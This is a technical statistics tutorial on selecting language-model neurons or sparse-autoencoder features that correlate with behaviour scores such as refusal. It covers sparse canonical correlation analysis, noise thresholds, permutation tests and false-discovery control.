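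We can add a fifth component, E, that has a correlation of 0.4 with refusal and −0.6 with harmfulness. A component that is active when the model refuses harmless requests might have these correlations. E's weight in the first pair is only 0.06, because its two correlations nearly cancel in the combined score, so a researcher who stopped at that pair would miss it. In the second pair, E has by far the largest weight, 0.72 in absolute value.

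The weights also depend on how often a behaviour appears among the scores. If three judges rated refusal and agreed perfectly, the table would contain score 1 three times, and C would move to the top with a weight of 0.99, ahead of A at 0.98 and B at 0.95. Full CCA avoids this because $\Sigma_Y$ accounts for the redundancy of the copies. $\Sigma_X$ is too large to estimate, but a hundred responses are enough to estimate $\Sigma_Y$ for three scores, so there is little reason to replace $\Sigma_Y$ with a diagonal matrix.

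### The alternating soft-threshold algorithm

The SVD gives every component some weight. Parkhomenko, Tritchler and Beyene (2009), in *Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis with Application to Genomic Data Integration*, introduced a sparse version for genetic data. As Coleman and colleagues restate it, the algorithm starts with the row averages of *K* as *u* and the column averages as *v*, and then repeats these steps:

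1. Set $u\leftarrow Kv$. Each component now has a value that measures its association with the current combination of scores.
2. Divide *u* by its length, so that the threshold in the next step means the same in every round.
3. Soft-threshold: $u_j\leftarrow\operatorname{sign}(u_j)\,\max(|u_j|-\lambda_u/2,\;0)$. Every weight moves towards zero by $\lambda_u/2$, and those that are smaller than this become exactly zero.
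4. Divide *u* by its length again.
5. Set $v\leftarrow K^{\top}u$ and apply steps 2 to 4 to *v*, with its own penalty $\lambda_v$.
6. Stop when *u* and *v* no longer change.

Without the third step, this is the power method, a standard way to compute an SVD. Each round multiplies *u* by $KK^{\top}$, which scales the part of *u* along $u_1$ by $d_1^2$ and the part along $u_2$ by $d_2^2$. In the example with four components, these factors are 1.139 and 0.151, so each round shrinks the unwanted part along $u_2$ about 7.5-fold relative to the part along $u_1$.

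Suppose we run the algorithm on that example with $\lambda_u=1$ and no penalty on the scores. The column averages are 0.425 and 0.2. After the second step, the weights of A, B, C and D are 0.627, 0.587, 0.511 and 0.045. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.127, 0.087, 0.011 and 0, so C only just survives. Because A and B now dominate *u*, the update of *v* gives more weight to score 2. In the second round, C's value before thresholding is 0.430, below the 0.5 threshold, so C drops out even though it has the largest single correlation. The algorithm settles on weights of 0.85 for A and 0.53 for B.

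Useful penalties are very small in a realistic problem, where a penalty of 1 would delete everything. If 16,384 features had equal weights, each weight in a vector of length 1 would be 0.008. Coleman and colleagues try a grid of values between 0 and 2 and keep the pair of penalties whose weights give the highest average correlation on responses left out of the fitting. With thousands of components, most of those values would have to be close to zero.

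To find a second pair, they subtract the first from the matrix, $K\leftarrow K-(u^{\top}Kv)\,uv^{\top}$, and run the algorithm again. Sparse vectors found this way are generally not perpendicular, so later pairs can partly repeat earlier ones. The researchers also replace ordinary correlations with rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme values, and report that this improved selection in their simulations. Rank correlations should suit SAE features, since a few very large activations can dominate an ordinary correlation.

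### The penalized matrix decomposition

Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie (2009), in *A penalized matrix decomposition, with applications to sparse principal components*, arrive at a similar procedure from an explicit objective. Applied to *R*, it is

$$\max_{u,v}\;u^{\top}Rv\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u\|\le1,\;\;\|v\|\le1,\;\;\sum_j|u_j|\le c_1,\;\;\sum_k|v_k|\le c_2.$$

The limits $c_1$ and $c_2$ do the work of the penalties. *A constrained singular value decomposition method that integrates sparsity and orthogonality* sets out the algorithm as follows:

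1. Start with random *u* and *v*, and compute $\delta=u^{\top}Rv$.
2. Soft-threshold $Rv$ and scale it to length 1 to get the new *u*. Choose the threshold so that the absolute weights add up to $c_1$.
3. Do the same with $R^{\top}u$ and $c_2$ to get the new *v*.
4. Recompute δ, and return to step 2 unless it has changed by less than a small tolerance.
5. Subtract $\delta uv^{\top}$ from the matrix and start again for the next pair.

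The main difference from the earlier algorithm is that the user sets a limit, $c_1$, on the sum of the absolute weights, and the threshold adjusts in every round. In the example, the final weights of 0.85 and 0.53 add up to 1.38, so setting $c_1=1.38$ gives the same answer. For a vector of length 1 with *k* non-zero entries, the absolute values add up to at most $\sqrt k$, so a solution that reaches the limit must contain at least $c_1^2$ components. With $c_1=\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$, such a solution has at least 20 components and may have many more. To get exactly 20, a researcher can replace soft-thresholding with a rule that keeps the 20 largest entries in each round.

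Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution. Each step optimises one side while holding the other fixed, so the process can stop at a local optimum. With a handful of scores, an easy precaution is to start from the ordinary $v_1$ and from a few random vectors, then keep the result with the largest $u^{\top}Rv$.

### With one score, the method is marginal screening

When *q* = 1, the matrix *R* is a single column, $r=(r_1,\dots,r_p)^{\top}$, which is the list of marginal correlations. Its SVD has one term:

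$$r=\|r\|\cdot\frac{r}{\|r\|}\cdot1.$$

So $d_1=\|r\|$, $v_1=1$ and $u_1=r/\|r\|$. The first singular vector is the list of marginal correlations, rescaled to length 1. Soft-thresholding keeps component *j* if and only if

$$\frac{|r_j|}{\|r\|}>\frac{\lambda_u}{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad|r_j|>\frac{\lambda_u\|r\|}{2}.$$

This is marginal screening with a threshold of $\lambda_u\|r\|/2$. The algorithm finishes after one round because there is nothing to adjust in *v*. The penalized matrix decomposition gives the same ranking and differs only in how it sets the threshold. If 16,384 features have a typical correlation of 0.1, then $\|r\|$ is 12.8, and a penalty of $\lambda_u = 0.0625$ selects the features with correlations above 0.4.

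With a single yes/no label, diagonal sparse CCA therefore has no advantage over marginal screening. It misses the same components and returns the same groups of near-duplicates.

With several scores, the first step of each round computes every component's covariance with the single combined score $\mathbf{Y}v$, since $Rv=\tfrac1n\mathbf{X}^{\top}(\mathbf{Y}v)$. Diagonal sparse CCA is thus marginal screening against a combined score whose weights come from the same data. Estimating those weights gives the method extra freedom to fit noise, so a permutation test has to re-estimate them in every shuffle.

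### What it costs to ignore correlation among components

In the earlier example of $y=x_1-0.5\,x_2$, diagonal sparse CCA gives the second component a weight of zero and reaches a correlation of 0.87, while full CCA uses both components and reaches 1.

Correlated components also tend to be selected or dropped together. According to *Association of repeatedly measured intermediate risk factors for complex diseases*, soft-thresholding that ignores dependence within a set selects or deletes whole groups of highly correlated variables.

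Several methods keep the correlations within each set. Wilms and Croux (2015), in *Sparse canonical correlation analysis from a predictive point of view*, alternate between two lasso regressions. One predicts the current combined score from the components, and the other predicts the current sum of components from the scores. In their simulations, this method clearly outperformed the diagonal methods when the variables within each set were correlated. With a single score, it reduces to one lasso regression, so the choice between diagonal and full sparse CCA extends the choice between marginal screening and the lasso to several scores.

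*Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions* (Donnat and Tuzhilina, 2024) presents a method designed for one large set of variables and one small set, here many components and few scores. The method estimates the scores' covariance matrix $\Sigma_Y$ in full, uses it to make the scores uncorrelated, and then predicts them from the components with a penalised regression.

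Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, extended this approach to two large sets. Their method, ECCAR, estimates a single *p* by *q* matrix *B* by minimising

$$\tfrac12\left\|\tfrac1n\mathbf{X}B\mathbf{Y}^{\top}-I\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j,k}|B_{jk}|,$$

and then takes the SVD of *B*. Without the penalty, the solution satisfies $\Sigma_XB\,\Sigma_Y=\Sigma_{XY}$, so *B* corrects for correlation on both sides. If both covariance matrices were identity matrices, *B* would simply be the cross-correlation matrix with every entry soft-thresholded.

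Wu and colleagues compared the methods on real data, including a dataset of 30 samples, each with 3,869 gene-activity measurements and 476 measurements of small regulatory RNAs. Many of the genes were highly correlated. The method of Witten and colleagues returned two nearly identical canonical pairs, with correlations above 0.90 between them, while ECCAR found two distinct pairs.

Another of their datasets has dimensions closer to those of a study of model behaviour. It has 106 people, 5,995 measures of how strongly pairs of brain regions vary together, and 14 scores of everyday behaviour such as communication and coping. The table gives the median prediction error on people left out of the fitting, with the interquartile range.

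| Method | Test error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ECCAR, penalty on whole rows of *B* | 1.76 (1.39–2.16) | 619 |
| ECCAR, penalty on single entries | 2.19 (1.84–2.63) | 412 |
| Parkhomenko and colleagues | 2.33 (1.81–2.62) | 26 |
| Witten and colleagues, cross-validated | 2.48 (2.23–2.92) | 250 |
| Wilms and Croux, cross-validated | 3.17 (2.16–3.43) | 11,372 |

The plain version of ECCAR did only slightly better than Parkhomenko and colleagues' algorithm, which ignores correlation and was about 16 times faster. Penalising whole rows, which removes a brain measure for all 14 scores at once, improved results more. Wilms and Croux's method, which also allows for correlation, did worst. In a third dataset, on alcohol-use disorder, ECCAR had the lowest test error, but a version of Witten and colleagues' method had a higher test correlation (0.48 compared with 0.40). With around 100 samples,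 modelling the correlations does not reliably improve results.

### How much data it takes to find the true subset

The theory of sparse CCA assumes that $s_u$ components and $s_v$ scores have non-zero weights in the population, and asks how many responses are enough to find them. Gao, Ma and Zhou (2014), in *Sparse CCA*, showed how accurately any method can estimate the component weights. For a single pair with canonical correlation ρ, the best achievable squared error in the weighted sum of components is, up to a constant factor,

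$$\frac{s_u\left(1+\log(e\,p/s_u)\right)}{n\rho^2}.$$

The sum has variance 1, so setting all the weights to zero would give an error of 1. For 20 relevant features out of 16,384 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives an error of 6.5 with 108 responses and 0.35 with 2,000. The constant is unknown, but 108 responses seem far too few for this task, while 2,000 might be enough. The number of scores does not appear in the formula, but additional scores can help by raising ρ, since doubling ρ cuts the required number of responses to a quarter.

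The method that attains this error has to search through all subsets. Gao, Ma and Zhou also give a fast method, but it needs *n* to be at least a constant times $s_us_v\log(p+q)/\rho^2$. The required *n* therefore grows with the product of the two sparsity levels, whereas for the slow method it grows only with their sum, apart from logarithms.

They then show, using the planted clique problem, that fast methods probably cannot avoid this. In that problem, each pair of *N* points in a random network is linked with probability ½, and the task is to tell whether someone has also picked *k* of the points and linked them all to each other. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this when *k* is much smaller than $\sqrt N$. Gao, Ma and Zhou show that a fast sparse CCA method that worked with substantially fewer responses than the product rule requires would also solve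 the problem for such small *k*.

The barrier matters little when there are only a few behaviour scores. The theorem concerns two equally large sets of variables, each at least twice the number of samples. With three scores, $s_v$ is at most 3, so the product is at most three times $s_u$. The barrier would become serious if a researcher collected hundreds of automatic ratings for each response and expected dozens of them to be relevant.

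An accurate weighted sum can still include wrong components. Laha and Mukherjee (2021), in *On Support Recovery with Sparse CCA*, studied exact recovery of the subset and found four regimes as the number of relevant variables on both sides grows. The last two columns give their limits for 16,384 features and three scores, without the unknown constants.

| Regime | Number of relevant variables | *n* = 108 | *n* = 2,000 |
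|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: known fast methods work | up to $\sqrt{n/\log(p+q)}$ | 3 | 14 |
| Difficult: a specialised fast method works if *p* + *q* is of the same order as *n* | up to $\sqrt n$ | 10 | 45 |
| Hard: probably no fast method works | up to $n/\log(p+q)$ | 11 | 206 |
| Impossible for any method | beyond that | over 11 | over 206 |

They also prove that no method can recover the exact subset unless the smallest non-zero weight is at least of order $\sqrt{\log(p-s_u)/n}$, which is about 0.30 for 108 responses and 0.07 for 2,000. Twenty uncorrelated features with equal weights would each have a weight of 0.22, which is below the value for 108 responses but above the value for 2,000.

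Wu and colleagues give conditions under which ECCAR selects no irrelevant variable. The number of responses must be at least a constant times $(s_u+s_v)\,s_us_v\log(p+q)$, which is about 13,400 for 20 features and three scores before multiplying by the constant. The irrelevant components must also be nearly uncorrelated with the relevant ones. In the simplest case, with 20 uncorrelated relevant features and three uncorrelated relevant scores, this condition fails if any irrelevant feature has a correlation above 0.065 with even one relevant feature. SAE features with near-duplicates will not meet it. The correlation condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so ECCAR can still succeed when it isn't met, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Finding every relevant variable also requires each one to have a strong enough signal.

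As in regression theory, selecting a near-duplicate whose true weight is zero counts as a false positive here. ECCAR tends to keep only one member of a correlated group, as the lasso does. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing one representative per group beforehand or adding a penalty that keeps groups together.

These results are worst-case results, and the worst case is a flat signal, in which all the relevant variables have equally small weights. Xu, Wang and Eldar (2026), in *Beyond the Flat-Spike*, examined signals in which a few variables carry most of the weight. They assume that the squared weights, sorted by size, fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$, with a rate $\alpha_u$ for one set and $\alpha_v$ for the other. If each set has *k* relevant variables, their algorithm needs a number of samples proportional, apart from logarithms, to

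$$k^{\max(1,\;2-\alpha_u-\alpha_v)}.$$

The exponent is 2 for flat signals, as in the product rule, and 1 once the two sides' rates of decline add up to 1 or more. A steep decline on one side can therefore make up for a flat signal on the other, because the algorithm uses the few strong variables on the first side to filter out noise while it looks for weak ones on the second. The algorithm starts with the largest entry of the cross-covariance matrix. In each round, it enlarges the subset by one variable per side and chooses all the members again, with weak variables entering only after the strong ones have fixed the direction.

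With few scores, the required sample size is modest even for flat signals. For 20 relevant features and three scores, with equal weights within each set, the general formula of Xu and colleagues gives 120 times a logarithm and a constant, compared with 800 for 20 variables on each side. But their guarantee concerns the direction of the weights, so it does not ensure that the exact subset is selected. It also assumes that the variables within each set are uncorrelated. The other theorems relax this assumption but require the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_X$ to stay below a fixed constant. This is even stricter than the sure-screening condition, which is probably hard to satisfy for language models.

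### Use on language models

No published study seems to have used sparse CCA to relate a language model's neurons or SAE features to behaviour scores, although a little-known one may exist. Cho and colleagues, for example, used a single outcome score for each benchmark.

The nearest case is an experiment by Wu and colleagues on a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They related 750 output coordinates to the frequencies of up to 1,000 words in posts from 20 internet discussion groups. Several of the ECCAR directions were easy to interpret. One separated posts about computer hardware from posts about operating systems and graphics, and another separated posts about guns and general policy from posts about the Middle East. The method of Wilms and Croux predicted held-out posts about as well but took 100 to almost 1,000 times longer. The two diagonal methods gave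 no clear directions.

This is evidence that correlation among a model's coordinates can make the diagonal shortcut unreliable. It is weaker evidence about which components to select for a behaviour, because the coordinates came from the encoder's output and the second table described the wording of the posts. Wu and colleagues also judged the directions by their word lists and prediction error, and did not check individual coordinates.

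## How large the best correlation gets in pure noise

With 50 labelled responses (*n*) and 100,000 candidate components (*p*), the best component will have a correlation above 0.6 with a refusal label about one time in three, even if none of the components is related to refusal. To judge a top correlation, we need to know how large it would get from noise alone with the same *n* and *p*.

### One unrelated component

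We assume that a component's activity is normally distributed and unrelated to the behaviour score. Subtracting the mean from its *n* values and scaling them to length 1 gives a point on a sphere in *n* − 1 dimensions, since fixing the mean removes one dimension. The scores, treated the same way, give a second point on this sphere, and the correlation *r* is the cosine of the angle between the two. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) uses this geometry to study the largest correlation that arises by chance.

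An unrelated normal component is equally likely to land anywhere on the sphere. We can rotate the sphere so that the scores lie on the first axis, and then *r* is the first coordinate of a random point. To generate such a point, draw *n* − 1 independent standard normal numbers *g* and divide by their length, so that

$$r^2=\frac{g_1^2}{g_1^2+g_2^2+\dots+g_{n-1}^2}\;\sim\;\text{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{n-2}{2}\right).$$

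This is the classical result from which Gong and colleagues start. The average of $r^2$ is $1/(n-1)$, so with 50 responses an unrelated component typically has a correlation of about 0.14 in one direction or the other. The probability that $|r|$ exceeds a cut-off *c* is

$$P_0(c)=a_n\int_c^1(1-u^2)^{(n-4)/2}\,du,\qquad a_n=\frac{2\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n-1}{2}\right)}{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n-2}{2}\right)}.$$

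The argument requires the component's values to be normally distributed, but the scores can be any fixed set, including yes/no labels. It also requires independent responses, so ten answers to the same prompt carry less information than ten answers to different prompts.

### The best of *p* unrelated components

If the components are also independent of each other, the probability that all *p* correlations stay below *c* is

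$$\Pr\left(\max_j|r_j|\le c\right)=\left(1-P_0(c)\right)^p.$$

The median of the maximum is the *c* at which this probability is ½, so $P_0(c)$ is about $0.693/p$. At the 5% threshold, which the best noise component exceeds in one study out of 20, $P_0(c)$ is about $0.051/p$. Any statistics package can compute both values of *c* from the quantiles of the beta distribution.

A rough formula shows what drives the size of the maximum. Apart from slowly varying factors, $P_0(c)$ is $(1-c^2)^{(n-2)/2}$. Setting this equal to $1/p$ gives

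$$c^2\approx1-p^{-2/(n-2)}=1-e^{-2\log p/(n-2)}\approx\frac{2\log p}{n}.$$

The usual approximation $\sqrt{2\log p/n}$ comes from the last step, which is accurate only when $\log p$ is much smaller than *n*. The table compares it with exact values. Each cell gives the median of the largest $|r|$, with the 5% threshold in brackets. The first value of *p* corresponds to one layer of the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs, the second is a round number, and the third corresponds to all 26 layers.

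| *n* | *p* = 16,384 | *p* = 100,000 | $\sqrt{2\log p/n}$ for *p* = 100,000 | *p* = 425,984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.78 (0.84) | 0.83 (0.87) | 1.07 | 0.85 (0.89) |
| 50 | 0.55 (0.61) | 0.59 (0.64) | 0.68 | 0.62 (0.67) |
| 108 | 0.38 (0.43) | 0.42 (0.46) | 0.46 | 0.44 (0.48) |
| 200 | 0.29 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.35) | 0.34 | 0.33 (0.36) |
| 500 | 0.18 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.22) | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.23) |
| 2,000 | 0.09 (0.10) | 0.10 (0.11) | 0.11 | 0.11 (0.12) |

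With 20 responses the approximation gives an impossible correlation of 1.07. With 50 it gives 0.68, which is above even the 5% threshold. From about 500 responses the approximation is close enough for planning, though still slightly high because it leaves out a term in $\log\log p$. Gong and colleagues derived a limit law that becomes accurate as *p* grows, whatever *n* is. For 50 responses and 100,000 components, the median from this law is within 0.001 of the exact median.

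Adding responses lowers the noise level much more than removing components does. With 108 responses, searching one layer instead of all 26 removes 96% of the candidates but lowers the median best correlation only from 0.44 to 0.38. Doubling the responses to about 200 lowers it to 0.33 while keeping every candidate.

The row for 108 responses matches the refusal experiment in CorrSteer, which used 27% of HarmBench (108 samples) to select features and 70% (280 prompts) for testing. The correlations of the selected features are also well above the stricter 5% threshold of 0.48.

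With *q* behaviour scores, the maximum is over *pq* correlations. If the scores are unrelated to each other, we can replace *p* with *pq* in the formulas. For 50 responses and 100,000 components, using three scores instead of one raises the median of the maximum from 0.59 to 0.61.

### How many noise components pass a threshold

A researcher who keeps everything above a threshold also needs to know how many noise components to expect. In *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, Hero and Rajaratnam (2011) studied the related problem of finding variables that correlate strongly with at least one other variable, and showed that the number of false discoveries rises abruptly once the threshold drops below a critical value. The same happens when we screen against a single score, where the expected number of noise components above *c* is $pP_0(c)$. The expected numbers for 50 responses and 100,000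 components are as follows.

| Threshold | Expected noise components above it |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0015 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.4 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 3,400 |

A researcher who lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 because the list looks short will therefore add about 400 noise components.

Hero and Rajaratnam place the critical value where the expected share of variables discovered, plotted against the threshold, has a slope of −1. For comparisons between two sets of *p* variables, this gives

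$$c_{\text{crit}}=\sqrt{1-k_n\,p^{-2/(n-4)}},$$

where $k_n$ depends only weakly on *n*. For comparisons within one set, *p* − 1 replaces *p*. With 500 variables in one set, the critical value is 0.41 for 100 samples, 0.56 for 50 and 0.96 for 10. Five hundred variables form 124,750 pairs, so it makes sense that the value for 50 samples is close to the 0.59 in the first table.

They also prove that when the variables depend only weakly on each other, the chance of at least one false discovery follows from a Poisson distribution. In our setting this chance is $1-e^{-pP_0(c)}$. For a threshold of $c = 0.6$, it is $1-e^{-0.41}$, or about 34%.

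They also show that if $N_a$ noise variables are expected to pass in one dataset and $N_b$ in a second, independent one, about $N_aN_b/p$ should pass in both. For example, if a threshold lets through 100 of 100,000 noise components in each of two batches of responses, an average of only 0.1 should pass in both. With 100 responses per batch, that threshold is a correlation of 0.32.

### When the components are correlated

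Neurons and SAE features are not independent of each other. Gong and colleagues analysed the case in which every pair of predictors has the same correlation ρ. Each predictor is then a mixture of a part common to all of them and a part of its own, so its correlation with the score is roughly

$$r_j\approx\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\tilde r_j+\sqrt{\rho}\;r_0,$$

where the $\tilde r_j$ belong to independent predictors and $r_0$ belongs to the common part. The first term shrinks the maximum. The second shifts all the correlations together, by an amount that varies from study to study.

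If ρ is 0.3, the median of the largest correlation for 50 responses and 100,000 components falls from 0.59 to about 0.53. The 5% threshold stays near 0.64, because in some studies the part the components share matches the labels by chance, which raises thousands of correlations at once. The formula for independent components therefore still gives a reasonable threshold here, but it is a poor guide to how many components will pass together.

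### Combining several noise components

Noise does even better when a researcher combines the selected components into one score. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, studied the highest correlation $R(s,p)$ that any weighted sum of *s* out of *p* predictors can reach with an unrelated score. For independent predictors, a small *s* and a large *n*,

$$n\,R(s,p)^2\;\approx\;Z_{(1)}^2+Z_{(2)}^2+\dots+Z_{(s)}^2,$$

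where the terms on the right are the *s* largest of *p* squared standard normal numbers. These fall off slowly. Among 425,984 of them, the largest is typically about 23 and the twentieth about 17, so the later predictors contribute almost as much as the first.

Suppose we have 2,000 responses and 425,984 independent noise features. The best single feature has a correlation of 0.11 with the labels. The 20 best have correlations of about 0.10 each, and if we flip signs to make these correlations all positive, the average of the 20 features has a correlation of about 0.40 with the labels. A combined detector that reaches 0.40 on the data used to choose its features may therefore contain nothing but noise.

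Fan and colleagues tested the idea on gene-activity data from 90 people, using 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, CHRNA6. The lasso selected 25 measurements, and a regression on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the target. This is lower than the 0.99 that the best 23 measurements typically reach in pure noise. With three measurements the correlation was 0.701, just above 0.690, the level that noise exceeds one time in ten. With four it was 0.726, below the corresponding level of 0.755.

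This comparison can be too strict because the noise benchmark uses the best of all possible subsets, which the lasso does not search for. In simulations with four relevant predictors among 400, the lasso's fit failed to beat the 5% noise threshold in 40% to 70% of datasets with 100 observations and in 2.5% to 19.5% of datasets with 160.

To calculate the benchmark for correlated predictors, Fan and colleagues keep the real table **X**, replace the scores with random normal numbers, find the best fit, and repeat this about a thousand times. The procedure, called a multiplier bootstrap, preserves the correlations among the predictors.

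### Features that are rarely active

The formulas so far assume normal or at least light-tailed data. Fan and colleagues note that the limit law for the maximum is sensitive to heavy tails. SAE features badly violate the light-tail assumption. According to Cho and colleagues, researchers consider it typical for an SAE feature to be active in fewer than 5% of cases.

Suppose that 5 of 50 responses are positive, say because the model cheated in them, and that a feature is active at the same level in exactly three responses. If it has no relation to cheating, the chance that all three are positives is

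$$\binom53\Big/\binom{50}3=\frac{10}{19{,}600}\approx0.0005.$$

When this happens, the feature's correlation with cheating is 0.76. In general, a feature that is active on *k* responses, all of them positive, has

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{k\,(1-\pi)}{(n-k)\,\pi}},$$

where π is the share of positive responses. The next table compares the true chance of such a match with the chance that the normal formula gives for a correlation at least as large.

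| Active responses, all positive | Correlation | True chance | Chance by the normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.008 | 0.000002 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.0005 | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.00002 | 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |

For features active on only three responses, the formula is wrong by a factor of nearly three million. Among 10,000 such features, about five will by chance be active only on positives, which gives them a correlation of 0.76. All five would exceed 0.64, the 5% threshold for 100,000 normally distributed components.

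The multiplier bootstrap would not reveal the problem. The beta distribution holds if either the component or the score is normal, and the bootstrap makes the scores normal, so its noise correlations follow the same formula that fails here.

Balanced labels make high correlations much less likely to arise by chance. If 25 of the 50 responses were positive, a feature active on just three responses, all positive, would have a correlation of 0.25, far too low to reach a short list. With 108 responses, half of them positive, a feature would need to be active on about 36, all positive, to reach 0.7. The danger is greatest for rare behaviours, where there may be only a handful of positive examples.

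### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids the normal assumption by using the actual data to build the noise distribution:

1. Compute the correlation of every component with the real labels, and record the largest absolute value, *M*.
2. Shuffle the labels across responses, leaving the table **X** as it is. Recompute all the correlations and record the largest absolute value, $M_1$.
3. Repeat the second step until there are *B* shuffled maxima, $M_1,\dots,M_B$.
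4. Compute the p-value

$$\frac{1+\#\{b:M_b\ge M\}}{B+1}.$$

Shuffling the labels breaks any link between components and behaviour. It preserves the number of positive labels, the correlations among components, and how often each feature is active. If no component is related to the behaviour, the real labelling is one of *B* + 1 equally likely orderings, so the formula adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. The p-value can therefore never be zero, and with 999 shuffles the smallest value is 0.001.

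Gong and colleagues run this kind of test at each step of a selection procedure to decide whether any useful predictor remains. To get a p-value, they divide the rank of the real maximum by the number of shuffles. In one of their simulations with independent predictors, stopping at the 5% level left an average of 0.10 irrelevant predictors in the model when they used 500 shuffles and 0.08 when they used their formula. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose the size of the model, left 1.85. When the predictors had correlations of 0.3 with each other, the averages were 0.07 for shuffling, 0.16 for the formula and 4.72 for cross-validation. None of the three methods missed a relevant predictor in either setting.

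The same shuffles can test individual components. For component *j*, we replace *M* in the p-value with $|r_j|$, which compares each component with the largest absolute correlation in each shuffle. A laptop can do 1,000 shuffles in minutes, even for all the neurons of Gemma 3 4B and 2,000 responses, because the calculation is one large matrix product.

In the cheating example, nearly every shuffle gives at least one of the 10,000 rare features a correlation of 0.76, unless the features are mostly copies of each other. A feature with that correlation then has a p-value of about 0.99, so the five false leads are no longer significant.

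The drawback is that rare features raise the threshold for every other component. A neuron that is active on all responses and has a correlation of 0.70 with cheating would fail too, although noise alone would almost never give such a neuron a correlation that high. One solution is to drop features active on only a few responses before looking at the labels. Another is to convert each correlation into a p-value for that component alone, and then compare the smallest p-value with the smallest from each shuffle.

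No method can compensate for a shortage of positive examples. There are only 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 positives from 50 responses, so a shuffling test of a single component cannot give a p-value below about 4.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, requires a p-value of at most 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for 100,000 components. Only a component that perfectly separates the positives from the other responses could pass.

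### Two error rates

If we select every component whose p-value from the shuffled maxima is at most 0.05, we control the family-wise error rate at 5%, which means that in at least 95% of studies we will select no component that is unrelated to the behaviour.

Controlling the false discovery rate allows some mistakes in return for a longer list. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which starts from a separate, uncorrected p-value for each component. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most $0.1\,k/p$, and selects the first *k* components. On average, no more than 10% of the selected components should be unrelated to the behaviour.

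Controlling the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate can find many more of the related components. Suppose we have 200 responses and 100,000 components, of which 200 have a true correlation of 0.3 with the behaviour and the rest have none. Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5% requires a sample correlation of about 0.35, which about 48 of the related components will reach. Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% lowers the threshold to about 0.26, which selects about 142 related components and 16 unrelated ones.

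The 16 irrelevant components would do little harm in a detector, but a researcher who plans to study each component by hand, or to name one in a paper as a refusal neuron, should control the family-wise error rate. When no component is related to the behaviour, the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate, because every selected component is then a false positive.

Near-duplicates make the false discovery rate harder to interpret. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the average share of false selections across many studies. If 30 copies of one feature match the labels by chance, the procedure selects them all, and the share in that study may be far above 10%. Its guarantee also assumes that the p-values are independent or depend on each other in certain positive ways.

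### A cut-off relative to the rest of the layer

Some studies use a threshold that controls neither rate. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, select feedforward neurons and then train only those, to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. In each layer, they fit a linear classifier that separates harmful from benign prompts, using each neuron's maximum activation over the prompt. They then standardize the classifier's weights within the layer,

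$$z_j=\frac{w_j-\bar w}{s_w},$$

where $\bar w$ and $s_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights. They keep the neurons with a positive weight and a $z_j$ above a cut-off. They tried cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4, and their main results match those for 3.

This rule compares each neuron with the others in its layer, so it will select some even if the labels are random. If the weights in pure noise are roughly normal, about 0.135% of them will be more than three standard deviations above the mean. That is 14 neurons in a layer of 10,240, or about 470 in a model with as many neurons as Gemma 3 4B. Collecting more prompts does not reduce the number, because the noise weights and their standard deviation shrink together. The rule also can't select more than a tenth of a layer, even if half its neurons track harmfulness, because at most a tenth of any set of numbers can be more than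 three standard deviations above its mean.

Behrouzi and colleagues offer evidence that their selections are more than noise. When they changed the set of harmful prompts, the old and new selections had an average Jaccard overlap of 90%, while two selections from unrelated noise would overlap by less than 0.1%. But they used the same benign prompts both times, so part of any chance pattern would carry over. They also report an average overlap of 77% when they changed only the classifier's random seed. Because the prompts stayed the same, this figure measures how stable the fitting is and doesn't help rule out sampling noise.

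The lowest cut-off, which selects the most neurons, gave the best protection. After training, attacks meant to trick the model into answering harmful requests succeeded 0.54% of the time with a cut-off of 2, compared with 1.1% for 3 and 3.7% for 4. A few hundred irrelevant neurons may do no harm when the aim is to choose which weights to train. But the same cut-off would be a poor basis for claiming that each selected neuron varies with harmfulness, since it would select a similar number of neurons if the labels were shuffled.

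## The null must repeat the whole selection procedure

Many studies select components in several steps. A screen reduces thousands of components to a few dozen, a search picks the penalty, and sparse CCA then fits the weights. A common mistake is to test only the last step, as if those few dozen components had been chosen at random.

### Why the usual p-value is too small

The argument has three premises:

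1. The screen uses the behaviour scores, so it favours components that match the scores in this sample, including those that match by chance.
2. A standard test of the final model works out how strong the association would be in noise if the researcher had chosen the components without using the scores.
3. Unrelated components that pass the screen match the scores better than unrelated components chosen without it.

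The test therefore compares the final association with a null distribution that is too low, so the p-value is too small. For 108 responses and 16,384 unrelated features, the best feature typically has a correlation of 0.38 with the labels. A standard test of that one feature gives a p-value of about 0.00004. But noise produces a best correlation at least this high in half of such studies, so the correct p-value is 0.5.

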